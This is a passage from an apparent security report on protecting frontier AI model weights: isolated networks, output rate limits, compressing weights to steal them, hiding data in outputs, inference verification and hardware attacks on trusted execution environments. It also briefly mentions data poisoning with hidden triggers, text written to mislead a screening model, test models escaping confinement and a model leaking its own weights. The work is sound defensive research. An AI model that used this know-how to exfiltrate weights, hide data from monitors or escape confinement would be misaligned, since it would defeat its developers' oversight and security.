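The most serious problem for a separate tier is that a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the easiest one to steal. Brass-Gershovich et al. and Nevo both list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around a company's main defences.

Suppose a company runs its best model at 20 sites, and each site has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 sites keep them for a year is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one site loses them is about 33%.

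If the company puts another copy in a perfectly secure enclave, the risk is still 33%. If it instead upgrades 19 of the 20 sites so that each has only a 0.1% yearly risk, the total falls to about 3.8%. Roughly half of that comes from the site it did not upgrade.

Real sites aren't independent, because they often share software and administrators. In the extreme case where one flaw exposes either all 20 sites or none, the total risk is only 2%. The true figure would be between 2% and the figure for independent sites, so extra copies still add risk unless the sites can only fail together.

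A high-security tier protects a model's weights only if every copy stays inside it, including backups, versions saved partway through training, compressed versions and anything on a cloud partner's servers. If a company also serves the model to the public from ordinary data centres, keeping a copy in an enclave does almost nothing to protect the weights. The enclave could still protect secret documents that people give to the copy inside it.

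### Models that stay inside the company

Supporters of a separate tier can reply that a company uses its most sensitive models internally before running them at 20 sites, and may never release some of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers, and the transitions between these stages are natural points to change the level of security. A model that automates research can be valuable to the company in the first two stages, when it has no outside users.

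This is a good reply, but companies can get most of the benefit by keeping one copy instead of 20, which is much cheaper than building an enclave. With the same 2% yearly risk per site, the chance of at least one loss over six months is about 18% for 20 ordinary sites and about 1% for a single ordinary site. An enclave with a tenth of that site's risk would reduce the chance to 0.1%.

The enclave matters more if a state singles out that one copy. A 2% risk may be reasonable for a site that faces scattered attacks, but RAND's experts judged that many attack methods would be far more likely than that to succeed in a top-priority state operation. Keeping only one copy is therefore not enough to protect it from such an attacker in an ordinary building.

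The reply also works only if the model stays inside the facility from training onward. If a company trains a model in an ordinary data centre and then moves it, a thief may already have a copy. Nevo's emergency shelters have this weakness. They can protect a model from the day it arrives if the company deletes every copy outside, but they can't undo an earlier theft.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by placing training, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings inside weight enclaves. This makes the tier much larger than a few rooms for running a finished model, because training needs far more accelerators.

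The protection for the weights also largely ends when the company releases the model through ordinary data centres. A developer under pressure from competitors might keep a model internal for only a few months. It could extend the protection by selling a weaker model and keeping the strongest one for its own research, but it would then give up the revenue from its best model. That loss will be easier to accept if internal research becomes the main source of a model's value, as Thiergart and colleagues expect.

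### Research methods leak through people

Even if the weights are perfectly protected, a thief could gain the same abilities by stealing the training methods. Using a stolen method takes more work than using a stolen model, which is ready straight away, but the thief can then apply the method to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some methods are strategically more valuable than any single model.

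These methods are also harder to guard. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence gathering, including from careless talk by staff, the most important threat. The researchers give the example of the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Someone could have given away this idea, one of the most important in the field, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

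Protecting research methods would be much more disruptive than protecting weights. At RAND's highest security level for research methods, staff can't work on sensitive methods from home, travel is restricted, and the company may need living quarters on site. People in one of the most secret compartments can't work in another, even though AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas.

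This objection weakens the case for a weights-only tier, but how much depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to follow it. A state that lacks the chips for a large training run may still have enough to use finished weights. Protecting the weights would deny that state a shortcut even if the methods leaked, but a well-equipped rival could use the leaked methods to train a similar model.

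A company can also protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that chooses SL4 for its weights and the equivalent of SL2 for its methods. For now, an SL5 facility protects weights much better than methods, because researchers know the methods and take that knowledge with them when they leave the building, including to conferences. If models take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know each method, and more of the secrets could stay inside the enclave.

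### Rivals can imitate a model from its outputs

Securing the weights also doesn't prevent distillation. If a model in an enclave answers millions of questions from the public, rivals can train an imitation on its answers. Some ideas spread even more easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say outsiders could readily notice and copy the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

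The formula can account for this, because the loss from theft is only what the thief gains beyond the best legal or easier alternative. If a rival could already get 70% of a model's value by imitating it, stealing the weights would add only the other 30%. This smaller loss could move a widely available commercial model out of the tier.

Imitation is a much weaker objection for unreleased models, because outsiders have no outputs to learn from unless they steal them, and a company can keep the outputs on the isolated network with the weights. So imitation mostly affects models that the least-protected-copy problem has already ruled out.

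### How long protection stays valuable

Falling costs are a more general problem. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

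The cost of matching a given score falls fastest for new abilities. The rate is 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, and still 4.7-fold a year two years later. Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a fall of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and they cite earlier work that found yearly falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

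These are prices for using a model, so they don't directly measure how quickly rivals catch up. Both models in the science example, for instance, came from OpenAI. Roodman and Bye also suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition drives the price down, so part of the fall may not come from better technology. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

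The cost of training a similar model is more relevant to theft, and estimates of it vary even more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving of computing needs every eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement a year. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher figure for developers who are following a leader, although a commenter there considers it an overestimate. Open models that trail by about a year suggest that, for many abilities, secrecy preserves a lead of months rather than decades.

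Theft of a model does less damage when its developer has a short lead over rivals. Suppose rivals will match a model 12 months after its developer finishes it. A thief who steals it on the first day gains 12 months, and one who steals it nine months later gains three. If a theft is equally likely on any day of that year, the average gain is six months.

For the research model in the table, this would halve the loss from $20 billion to $10 billion. The tier would still save $1.5 billion a year in expected losses at a cost of $1 billion. But if leaked methods halved the loss again, the expected saving would fall to $750 million, and even this model, the strongest candidate, would no longer qualify.

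However, some losses from theft last much longer than a developer's lead over its rivals. A thief could use a stolen model that does AI research to build its successors, and would keep those after rivals had matched the original. A weapon made with a stolen model stays dangerous after a free model can give the same help. A few research methods may also keep their value for years, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that others are useful for only weeks.

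Most AI secrets are short-lived, so protection is most valuable when a model is new, which is also when it has the fewest copies and no outside users. Even the six-month switch to SL5 that the task force hopes for would use up half of a 12-month lead if a company waited until its model was finished, so the company needs to decide on SL5 before training begins.

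## Isolating the network and limiting what can leave

A company that wants to keep every copy of a model inside from the first day of training has to bring its researchers and their tools inside as well. Most of their work doesn't require direct access to the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues propose an isolated network where people work, containing one or more weight enclaves where the protected models run.

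### One isolated network inside another

The outer network, which the draft standard calls the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can cover several data centres and remote offices if they all meet the same physical requirements. Researchers use this network to write code and run lower-risk models.

Any workload that reads the protected weights directly, including training and inference, has to run in a weight enclave. Machines in the enclave run only programs on an approved list. Staff test each program and then sign it cryptographically, so that the machines can detect any later changes.

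Nobody can write or edit code interactively inside a weight enclave. Many researchers are used to running a few lines, looking at the result and trying again, but in an enclave each attempt would need another round of testing and signing. If a round took four hours, a researcher would get two attempts in a working day.

Full human review of code would be far too slow for automated AI research, where models write and run experiments themselves. Thiergart and colleagues put these experiments in the outer network, in confined machines with few privileges. These can be physical computers or virtual ones, which are computers simulated in software. The code doesn't need a full human review because it has no direct access to the protected weights.

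Confinement can fail, as OpenAI's escaped test models showed. A program that broke out of its machine would reach the outer network, where it might find valuable research code. To steal the protected weights, it would still have to get into a weight enclave and get the data out.

### Code going in and an answer coming out

Suppose a researcher wants to use a software library from the internet to speed up training. The library first goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where automated tools screen it. If it passes, it moves into the outer network. The draft doesn't specify how it moves, but one option is a data diode, which would prevent anything from travelling back.

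The researcher then adapts the training program to use the library and tries it on a small model in a confined machine. Once it works, staff test the program for security, sign it and send it into the weight enclave. The accelerators check the signature before running the program.

Later, the researcher asks the protected model to suggest an experiment. The model produces 30,000 tokens of working notes, or about 120 kilobytes, followed by a 500-word plan of about 3 kilobytes. Software inside the weight enclave discards the notes, so only the plan uses capacity on the outgoing link. A less capable model in the outer network can turn the plan into code and run the experiment.

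The plan is still on an isolated network. A thief who smuggled weights out of the weight enclave the same way would need a second route to the outside world, such as a bribed employee or a hidden radio. But the experts RAND consulted estimated a 60 to 80% chance that a top-priority state operation could digitally reach an air-gapped network. The inner link is limited in case the outer barrier fails.

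### Why screening can't reliably stop poisoned data

Thiergart and colleagues require screening of any outside data that a model might take as input, including text, code, images, audio and video. Screening tools look for poisoned training data, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other material designed to make a model fail. Anything suspicious is quarantined, and people review all of it or a sample large enough to check how well the tools are working.

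Ordinary malware has to run on a computer, so a defender can test a suspicious program in isolation and watch what it does. A poisoned document is harder to test because it may contain only normal-looking text. Its effect might appear only after a model has trained on it, and only when a request contains a particular phrase, which defenders can't test for if they don't know it.

The amount of data makes this harder. Suppose a company screens a billion documents with a tool that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand. Reviewers would have a million false alarms to read, which at a minute each is about eight years of full-time work for one person. If an attacker had planted 250 poisoned documents and the tool caught 90% of them, 25 would still get through. A stricter setting would catch more but also produce more false alarms.

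Attackers can also target the screening. If a language model checks incoming code, the code can contain text written to mislead that model. A state could buy or steal a popular screening tool and practise against it until its malicious code passed.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are not enough against sophisticated attackers, and list reliable detection as an open question. Meanwhile, they want companies to record which version of a tool checked each piece of data, so that staff can scan it again when better tools arrive. This is useful for data that no model has trained on yet, but if a new scan finds poison in a finished model's training data, the company may have to repeat part of the training, which could take months.

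The staging area is still worth having because it gives the company a single place to use whatever detection methods exist. But an SL5 facility built today would be much less protected against poisoned data than against theft of the weights.

### How slow the exit has to be

The protection against theft rests on simple arithmetic. If a thief controls everything on a link, then

time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

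Sending a terabyte at one megabyte per second, the speed of a slow home internet connection, takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Stretching that to two years, or about 63 million seconds, requires limiting the link to about 16 kilobytes per second.

A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so this limit allows about 4,000 tokens per second, or 346 million per day. If each employee needed 100,000 tokens a day, the link could serve at most about 3,500 people. The actual number would be lower, because most employees would want their answers during working hours, and capacity left unused at night can't be saved for the day.

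A popular chatbot needs far more bandwidth. A service that sends out a million tokens per second transmits four megabytes per second, or a terabyte in about 2.9 days. Any link fast enough to serve its customers could therefore also carry a terabyte of stolen data out in the same time.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits would be barely noticeable or seriously disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that the effect depends on the workload. A few thousand researchers or intelligence analysts might hardly notice a limit that would make a mass-market product impossible.

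Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so it holds even if an intruder controls every computer in the weight enclave without anyone noticing. They haven't set a rate, which would depend on the model's size and how long the company needs protection. A model ten times larger could have a link ten times faster. A company that needs one year of protection instead of two could double the rate.

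They add that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Otherwise, the company has to find other controls. Automated research, the main use they have in mind, might not meet this condition. If 10,000 copies of a model each sent out 50 tokens per second to write code and operate confined machines, together they would produce two megabytes per second, enough to move a terabyte out in under six days.

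This is why Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only high-level plans and leaving the details to weaker models. If that cut the output by 99%, the rate would fall to 20 kilobytes per second, close to the two-year limit. However, the best model would no longer write most of the code. The company could instead move more of the work into the weight enclave, but the code would then need testing and signing.

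A speed limit also does not protect secrets that fit in a small file. At 16 kilobytes per second, a ten-kilobyte file describing a new training method gets out in under a second.

### Compressed weights and extra exits

The calculation assumes that the thief has to take the whole terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far someone could shrink a model to steal it. Companies also compress models, but their compressed models have to run quickly and well. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training.

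Brown and colleagues report compressing model weights by 16 to 100 times, relative to storing them at 16 bits each, with little loss of quality. In the attack they model, this cuts the time needed to steal the weights from months to days. The table applies their results to a model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 16 kilobytes per second | Rate that would hold out for two years |
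|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 8 bits each | 1 terabyte | 2 years | 16 kilobytes (4,000 tokens) per second |
| Compressed to 1.15 bits each | 144 gigabytes | 15 weeks | 2.3 kilobytes (570 tokens) per second |
| Compressed to 0.16 bits each | 20 gigabytes | 2 weeks | 0.3 kilobytes (80 tokens) per second |

The evidence for the middle row is mixed. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits each, then repaired it with about 0.01% as much data as its original training used. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion weights fell much further at 1.5 bits each, from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it had far less repair training.

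The bottom row is more speculative. It relies on a 70-billion-weight model whose compressed weights closely matched the originals, but Brown and colleagues didn't fully test whether the compressed model still worked. Their results suggest that larger models are easier to compress, which would make frontier models harder to protect. A cautious designer would plan for at least the middle row, which means limiting the link to hundreds of tokens per second instead of thousands.

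Making the weights harder to compress barely helps. Brown and colleagues trained a model for this purpose and gained only 3 to 10%. They had more success with a hidden watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. It survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark also can only help trace a theft after it has happened.

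The calculation assumes that the thief can use every byte on the link. If software inspects the traffic, the thief may have to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers, a practice called steganography. Brown and colleagues assume that at most a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. At that rate, the theft would take 20 years instead of two, as long as the inspection keeps working.

The type of output matters even more. The same researchers estimate that ten pages of text a day come to about 30 kilobytes per user, while half an hour of speech adds nearly 29 megabytes. A link sized for voice would therefore be nearly a thousand times faster than one sized for text. They suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that produce speech and images, so that the protected machines could send out only text and other machines could turn it into speech.

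The last assumption is that data can leave through only one link. A thief who controls ten links of 16 kilobytes per second can send a different tenth of the weights through each and finish in ten weeks instead of two years. This works whether the links belong to one weight enclave or to ten that hold copies of the same model. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined outgoing traffic from all of these links, including security logs, error reports and anything else that regularly leaves.

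### Checking answers for hidden data

A faster link would be safer if a defender could show that almost none of the output contained hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking this by repeating some of the model's work on a second, trusted computer.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A starting number called a seed determines the random choices. Anyone who reruns the request with the same model and seed should get almost exactly the same answer. If an intruder has changed words in the original answer to encode stolen data, the two answers will not match.

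The match isn't perfect even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can vary with how busy the machine is, which occasionally changes the token chosen. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens could vary this way. An intruder can hide only a small amount of data in those choices without standing out.

The system logs every request, answer and seed, and the trusted computer rechecks a random sample. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. With a model of 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the output, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of tokens. At that limit, an undetected theft that would have taken one day would take more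 than 200 days.

With the same percentage, stealing the weights through the chatbot that produces a million tokens per second would take about 19 months instead of 2.9 days. That might be enough to defend a mass-market service, but a thief who compressed the weights to 1.15 bits each could steal them in about 12 weeks.

The guarantee is also weaker than a hardware limit. It assumes that intruders can't tamper with the trusted computer or the logs, can't predict which answers it will check and have no other way to get data out. These are strong assumptions when the intruder is a state, and under RAND's SL4 companies should already avoid relying on software at critical points. Rinberg and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on ordinary chat requests, and they note that an attacker might find requests that leave more room for variation. The check also wouldn't detect a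 model that leaks its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would do the same.

Checking outgoing traffic and limiting its speed work best together. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, so that the theft is over before anyone can respond. A hardware limit on total outgoing traffic helps against this attack, but a check that raises the alarm an hour later does not. If a thief steals slowly enough to stay under the limit, the check reduces how much of the permitted traffic can carry stolen data.

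### What Anthropic has built

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Security systems can also block traffic if its volume looks unusual. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these controls preliminary and experimental, and gives no rates. The Level 3 security standard did not cover state attackers. The controls helped early on by making Anthropic work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect intrusions. Anthropic described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it might need later.

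In May 2026, however, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would slow its staff down, and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes didn't have matching physical security, and the roadmap doesn't include the size of the slowdown.

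Anthropic has made more progress on checking outputs. One of its employees co-wrote the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, and by October 2026 a prototype was checking that outputs in the company's live service came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also began to sign all internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault. Both systems suggest that checking can work in a large commercial service, but there has been no public test of either against a skilled attacker.

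A leading developer is running early versions of both defences on a network that still serves the public. Nobody has yet shown that frontier research can continue at a reasonable speed under the full design. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart called it an open question whether companies could continue inference at SL5 at all.

### Training across several sites

Isolation is harder when a company's computers are in different cities. Thiergart and colleagues allow the outer network to span several sites, but all traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If one device has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the data. For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a way through each device and the two have nothing in common, the chance of getting through both is 1%.

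The extra device also makes the link less reliable, because a failure in either device cuts the connection. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for devices that block all traffic when they fail.

It is also unclear whether two devices are enough. A state might tamper with both before delivery, or break into a computer at one end of the link, where the data is unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues list whether long-distance links can be secured against states as one of their three main open questions, and ask for evidence either way.

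The rules are stricter for weight enclaves, each of which occupies a single facility, because no network may connect one directly to another. If a company needs to move more data than the outgoing limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted disks.

A courier who delivers 100 terabytes a day on disks moves an average of more than a gigabyte per second, about 70,000 times the 16-kilobyte limit. But the delay is a problem for training, because in each step the accelerators work out how to adjust the weights, then combine their results before starting the next step. For a large model, the adjustments can take up as much space as the weights.

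If a training step takes ten seconds, two sites that exchange disks once a day will each complete 8,640 steps between exchanges. By then their copies of the model will have diverged, and combining them may lose some of what each has learned. A single one-terabyte exchange over the outgoing link would take two years.

Reinforcement learning might be easier to split across sites. The model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which separate sites can run with slightly outdated copies of the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving the results by disk and combining them once a day, but call the idea speculative. They accept that these rules may make training across several sites infeasible, in which case a company would need one site large enough for its biggest training run.

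Couriers create their own security problem, because data carried on a disk bypasses the speed limit on the network link. The disk's protection depends on its encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long and could leave a weight enclave in two thousandths of a second. A thief who copied a disk in transit and smuggled out its key would have the whole model, however slow the link was.

If long-distance links turn out to be insecure, researchers would also have to work where the data centres are, because the draft relies on the same kind of link to connect remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, to them. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that getting leading engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard.

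## Chips that hide their contents from the machine's operator

Encrypted weights are only as safe as their key, and some machine has to receive that key to run the model. Confidential computing tries to protect both the key and the decrypted weights by running the model inside a trusted execution environment. A key server holds the key and releases it only after the chip has proved what software it is running.

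### From switching on to the first answer

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the server starts, each layer of software calculates a fingerprint, called a hash, of the next layer before running it. Changing a single character of a program produces a completely different fingerprint. The protected area also creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected area, can decrypt it.

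The key server then sends a random number that it will never use again. The chip signs a report, called the attestation, containing that number, the fingerprints and the new public key. The random number shows that the report is new, so an intruder can't reuse an old one.

Next, the key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it back. The protected area recovers the decryption key, fetches the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in memory that the host can't read. Users' requests can then arrive encrypted, and the protected area encrypts each answer before sending it out.

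If an administrator replaces the approved program with one that copies the weights to a disk, the key server won't release the key, because the new program's fingerprint isn't on the list. The administrator could still steal the encrypted file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store such a file for years, until a stolen key or a quantum computer makes it readable.

### The approved program and the key server

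The approved program can decrypt the weights, so a flaw in it could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, general program that can load and run many different models, with as little outside software as possible. The developer and the cloud company should both be able to read its source code and check that the finished program matches it. One way to check is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then compile the source separately and compare the results.

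The company also has to remove program versions with known flaws from the approved list. If version 4 fixes a flaw but version 3 stays on the list, an intruder can load version 3, exploit the flaw and take the weights.

Where the key server runs matters just as much. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking a protected chip. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer has to build it securely and connect it over an outside network. The key server can also run inside a trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this third option.

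Under that requirement, a power failure could leave a company with a terabyte of weights that nobody can read. Some trusted execution environments can't store anything permanently, so a key server inside one has to keep the key in memory and stay switched on. RAND's SL5 also rules out any procedure for recovering lost keys. Running several key servers would make losing the key less likely, but each would be another target for attackers.

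For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key server only when a machine needs to load the weights. If the server is connected for ten minutes a week, an intruder can reach it only 0.1% of the time.

### Hiding the user's data or hiding the model

A service can advertise confidential computing and still leave either its users' data or its model exposed, because each needs its own design.

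To hide a user's data, their device checks the attestation and encrypts the request so that only the protected area can read it. Neither the cloud company nor the model's developer can see the request. But a genuine chip can also run a program that logs every request, so the user still needs a reason to trust the approved program.

In a design that hides the model, the developer checks the attestation before releasing the key to the weights. The cloud company may still decrypt users' requests on arrival and pass them on in readable form. A hospital considering such a service would need to ask whether its design hides the model or users' requests.

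Trask and colleagues built a system that protects both the model and the test questions. They used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google DeepMind model whose weights are secret, on private safety questions from outside organisations. The test ran on a protected Nvidia H100 accelerator. The outside testers couldn't copy the model, and Google DeepMind couldn't read the questions or train on them.

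Trask and colleagues point out that this works only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. The pilot's machines were in Google's own cloud, so Google had physical access to the hardware even though it wasn't supposed to see the questions. Nothing suggests that Google abused this access, but the testers had to trust that the hardware would keep the questions hidden from Google.

In a high-security enclave, protecting the model is usually the priority, and that protection has to cover training too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect a model during training: secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy every readable copy of the model at the end, or train the model inside a trusted execution environment. Their detailed design covers only inference.

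Even when a virtual machine is well protected, the people who manage it may be able to read its data. Many data centres use a program called Kubernetes to start and manage software on thousands of machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kubernetes administrators can use an ordinary management command to enter a protected virtual machine and read the data inside. The ENCLAVEX system releases keys only to the individual AI program, after that program has passed its own check, and stops administrators from saving a copy of the machine's memory.

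### What current accelerators offer

Confidential computing started with host processors, and accelerators gained it later. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine from the computer it runs on. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites an industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it.

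Nvidia's H100 and H200 extend the protection to the accelerator's memory and encrypt the data that passes between accelerator and host. But a program on the host processor usually handles the data in readable form before encrypting it for the accelerator, so that program needs its own trusted execution environment. Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell, the next generation, also relies on the host's trusted execution environment to isolate its memory and verify its code. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model running on an Nvidia chip.

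The links between accelerators also need protection, because a large model doesn't fit on a single accelerator. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least eight of them, and Kimi K3 would need at least 12. The chips exchange intermediate results while the model runs, and anyone who could tap an unencrypted link might learn users' data or details of the model.

Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, addresses this. It combines 72 accelerators and 36 host processors in one rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them and is the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted links between accelerators at SL5, so the platform is progress toward that level, but encrypting the links doesn't by itself make an accelerator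 independent of its host.

Intel is changing its host processors too. It will drop SGX, its older technology for protecting individual programs, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. It is also adding protected connections to other devices and encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which would help against thieves who store encrypted files to decrypt later.

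### How much slower a protected chip runs

Schambach and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slows a server with Intel processors and one H200. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with eight billion weights, with and without confidential computing. For the first two rows of the table, each request and each answer was 128 tokens long.

| Measure | Overhead under light load | Overhead under heavy load |
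|---|---|---|
| Total output | 63% (one request at a time) | 35% (64 requests at once) |
| Time between tokens | 74% (one request at a time) | 35% (64 requests at once) |
| Wait for the first token | 38% (32-token request) | 11% (1,024-token request) |

If every token takes 35% longer, the server still produces about three quarters as much as before. Almost all of the slowdown came from the chip makers' protections, and the extra checks Schambach and colleagues added made no measurable difference.

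Trask and colleagues give a much lower figure, under 5%, for the type of Google Cloud machine they used, but they took it from a 2023 source instead of measuring it in their pilot. The figures may differ because the tests measured different things. Calculations inside the accelerator can run at nearly full speed, while every exchange with the host must be encrypted. That would also explain why Schambach and colleagues found less overhead when the chip did more calculation per exchange.

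A frontier model does far more calculation per token than Llama 3.1 8B, so its overhead could be smaller. But it also runs on many accelerators, and a test with one H200 doesn't measure the overhead of encrypting the links between them. Forough and colleagues list the performance of protected accelerators on large language models as an open problem. Until someone publishes measurements from a full rack, a company planning an enclave can't confidently predict whether it will lose 5% of its computing power or 30%.

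Either loss is small compared with the slowdown from computing on encrypted data, which avoids the need for protected hardware. According to Forough and colleagues, such methods make the work 100 to 10,000 times slower.

### What someone with physical access can do

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the board can be built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) adds that the attacker must also control the operating system, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data even then.

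The researchers used the recordings to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, including keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. A key server would then accept the machine's attestation and send it the key that decrypts the weights.

Because Nvidia's protection relies on the host processor's, TEE.fail could also defeat Nvidia's attestation and run AI workloads with no protection. It did not need to read the accelerator's memory, which is in the same package as the chip and much harder to tap.

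A second attack followed in September 2026. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that discards some of the data a processor writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the memory encryption cannot check how recent it is.

On Intel's TDX, this let them read the memory of a protected virtual machine and make a machine with a hidden backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. AMD's SEV-SNP was also vulnerable. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting labour or research. Installing the device takes skill and a few minutes alone with the server, and the attacker can do the rest through software. RAND gives its weakest class of attacker a budget of $1,000, which is more than enough for the parts.

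De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might have those few minutes: a technician or contractor at the data centre, someone who handles the server or its memory before delivery, and police with a legal order.

Intel and AMD responded briefly to TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates, available from December 2025, for a different flaw that also requires physical access to exploit.

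The chip makers' memory encryption doesn't check whether data is current, which is a reasonable engineering choice because it has to keep up with large cloud workloads. But cloud companies sell the technology as protection from themselves, and they can open any server in their buildings.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Some recent attacks work entirely through software. *Mior* (2026) describes how an intruder who controls the host can interfere with AMD's protections as they start up and leave crucial parts switched off. The intruder can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers some of a protected machine's data from traces the machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share.

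A chipmaker can often fix flaws like these with an update, but it may have to redesign the chip to stop an interposer. However, an intruder who finds such a flaw before the maker does can use it from anywhere that can reach the host, and RAND's experts gave a top-priority state operation a more than 80% chance of finding and using an unknown software flaw.

Attestation also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without breaking a chip's encryption. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could secretly divert a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one (SC Media, *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). This is possible because the attestation covers the server's software but not its location. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the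 attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

### Why the building still needs guards

Protected chips are still worth having because they greatly reduce the number of people who could steal the weights. Suppose 300 administrators can log in to a company's servers remotely and 20 technicians can open the machines. On ordinary hardware, a spy service could succeed by recruiting any of the 320. If the chips work as designed, the administrators can no longer read the weights, so the service would have to recruit one of the 20 technicians or someone who approves software and controls the key server. Guards, cameras and a rule against working alone are much more practical for 20 people in one building than for 300 people working remotely.

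Without the guards, the chips provide much less protection. A company that put protected servers in an ordinary rented data centre would be relying on every technician there not to tamper with the memory.

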